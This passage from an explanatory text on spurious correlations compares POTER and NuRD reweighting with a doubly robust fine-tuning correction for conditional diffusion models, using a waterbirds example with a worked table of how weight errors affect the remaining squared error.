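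POTER needs more information than NuRD in one respect, because someone must label the background and check the bird in every validation photograph. But it doesn't need the nuisance for the training set, and it needs only one round of training. Jo and colleagues note that it depends on a representative validation set, and that they have not solved the case where a group is missing from that set. The reference distribution can leave out the common groups entirely, so POTER's weights are not designed to produce the nuisance-randomised distribution, and the checks on average weight and balance don't apply to them.

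### Doubly robust correction in diffusion models

Wrong weights do less damage when the model receives the nuisance as an input. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, apply this to diffusion models, which generate data instead of classifying it. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise ε added to an example and generates new examples by removing noise step by step. Their models receive both the label and the nuisance, and the aim is to generate good examples even for rare combinations of the two.

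They start from a model that has already trained on the biased data. Let b be its noise prediction, w the cross-fitted weight p(y)/p(y|z), and η a step size. They then fine-tune the model to predict

b + η · w · (ε − b)

This has the form of a doubly robust estimator, which adds a weighted correction to a model's prediction. If the original model is right, ε − b averages to zero and wrong weights do no harm. Otherwise, the correction moves the model towards the right answer, and the steps are largest for rare combinations.

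Their proof shows how large an error in the weights the method can tolerate. With enough data and a flexible model, the squared error for a given combination is multiplied by (1 − ηw)². For the birds, with η = 0.2:

| Weight used | Squared error that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.556, correct for matched birds | 79% |
| 5, correct for mismatched birds | 0% |
| 2.5, half the correct value | 25% |
| 10, twice the correct value | 100% |
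| 50, ten times the correct value | 8,100% |

The error shrinks as long as ηw stays between 0 and 2, so even inaccurate weights help if the step size is small enough. A single huge weight can still ruin the result or require a step size so small that the error barely shrinks.

On simulated data, the fine-tuned models predicted noise about as accurately as models trained from scratch for the target distribution. Sakurai and Yamanishi also generated data based on law-school records and online comments. Classifiers trained on these data had smaller differences between groups, for example in false-positive rates.

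NuRD's predictor lacks this robustness. The best noise prediction for a waterbird on land is the same however often that combination occurs, so the weights affect only how well the model learns it. Sakurai and Yamanishi prove that even their ordinary weighted loss is Neyman-orthogonal for this reason. A bird classifier doesn't receive the background as a separate input, and its best prediction for an image depends on how often each bird appears on each background in the weighted data. Errors in the weights therefore change that best prediction, even with unlimited data.
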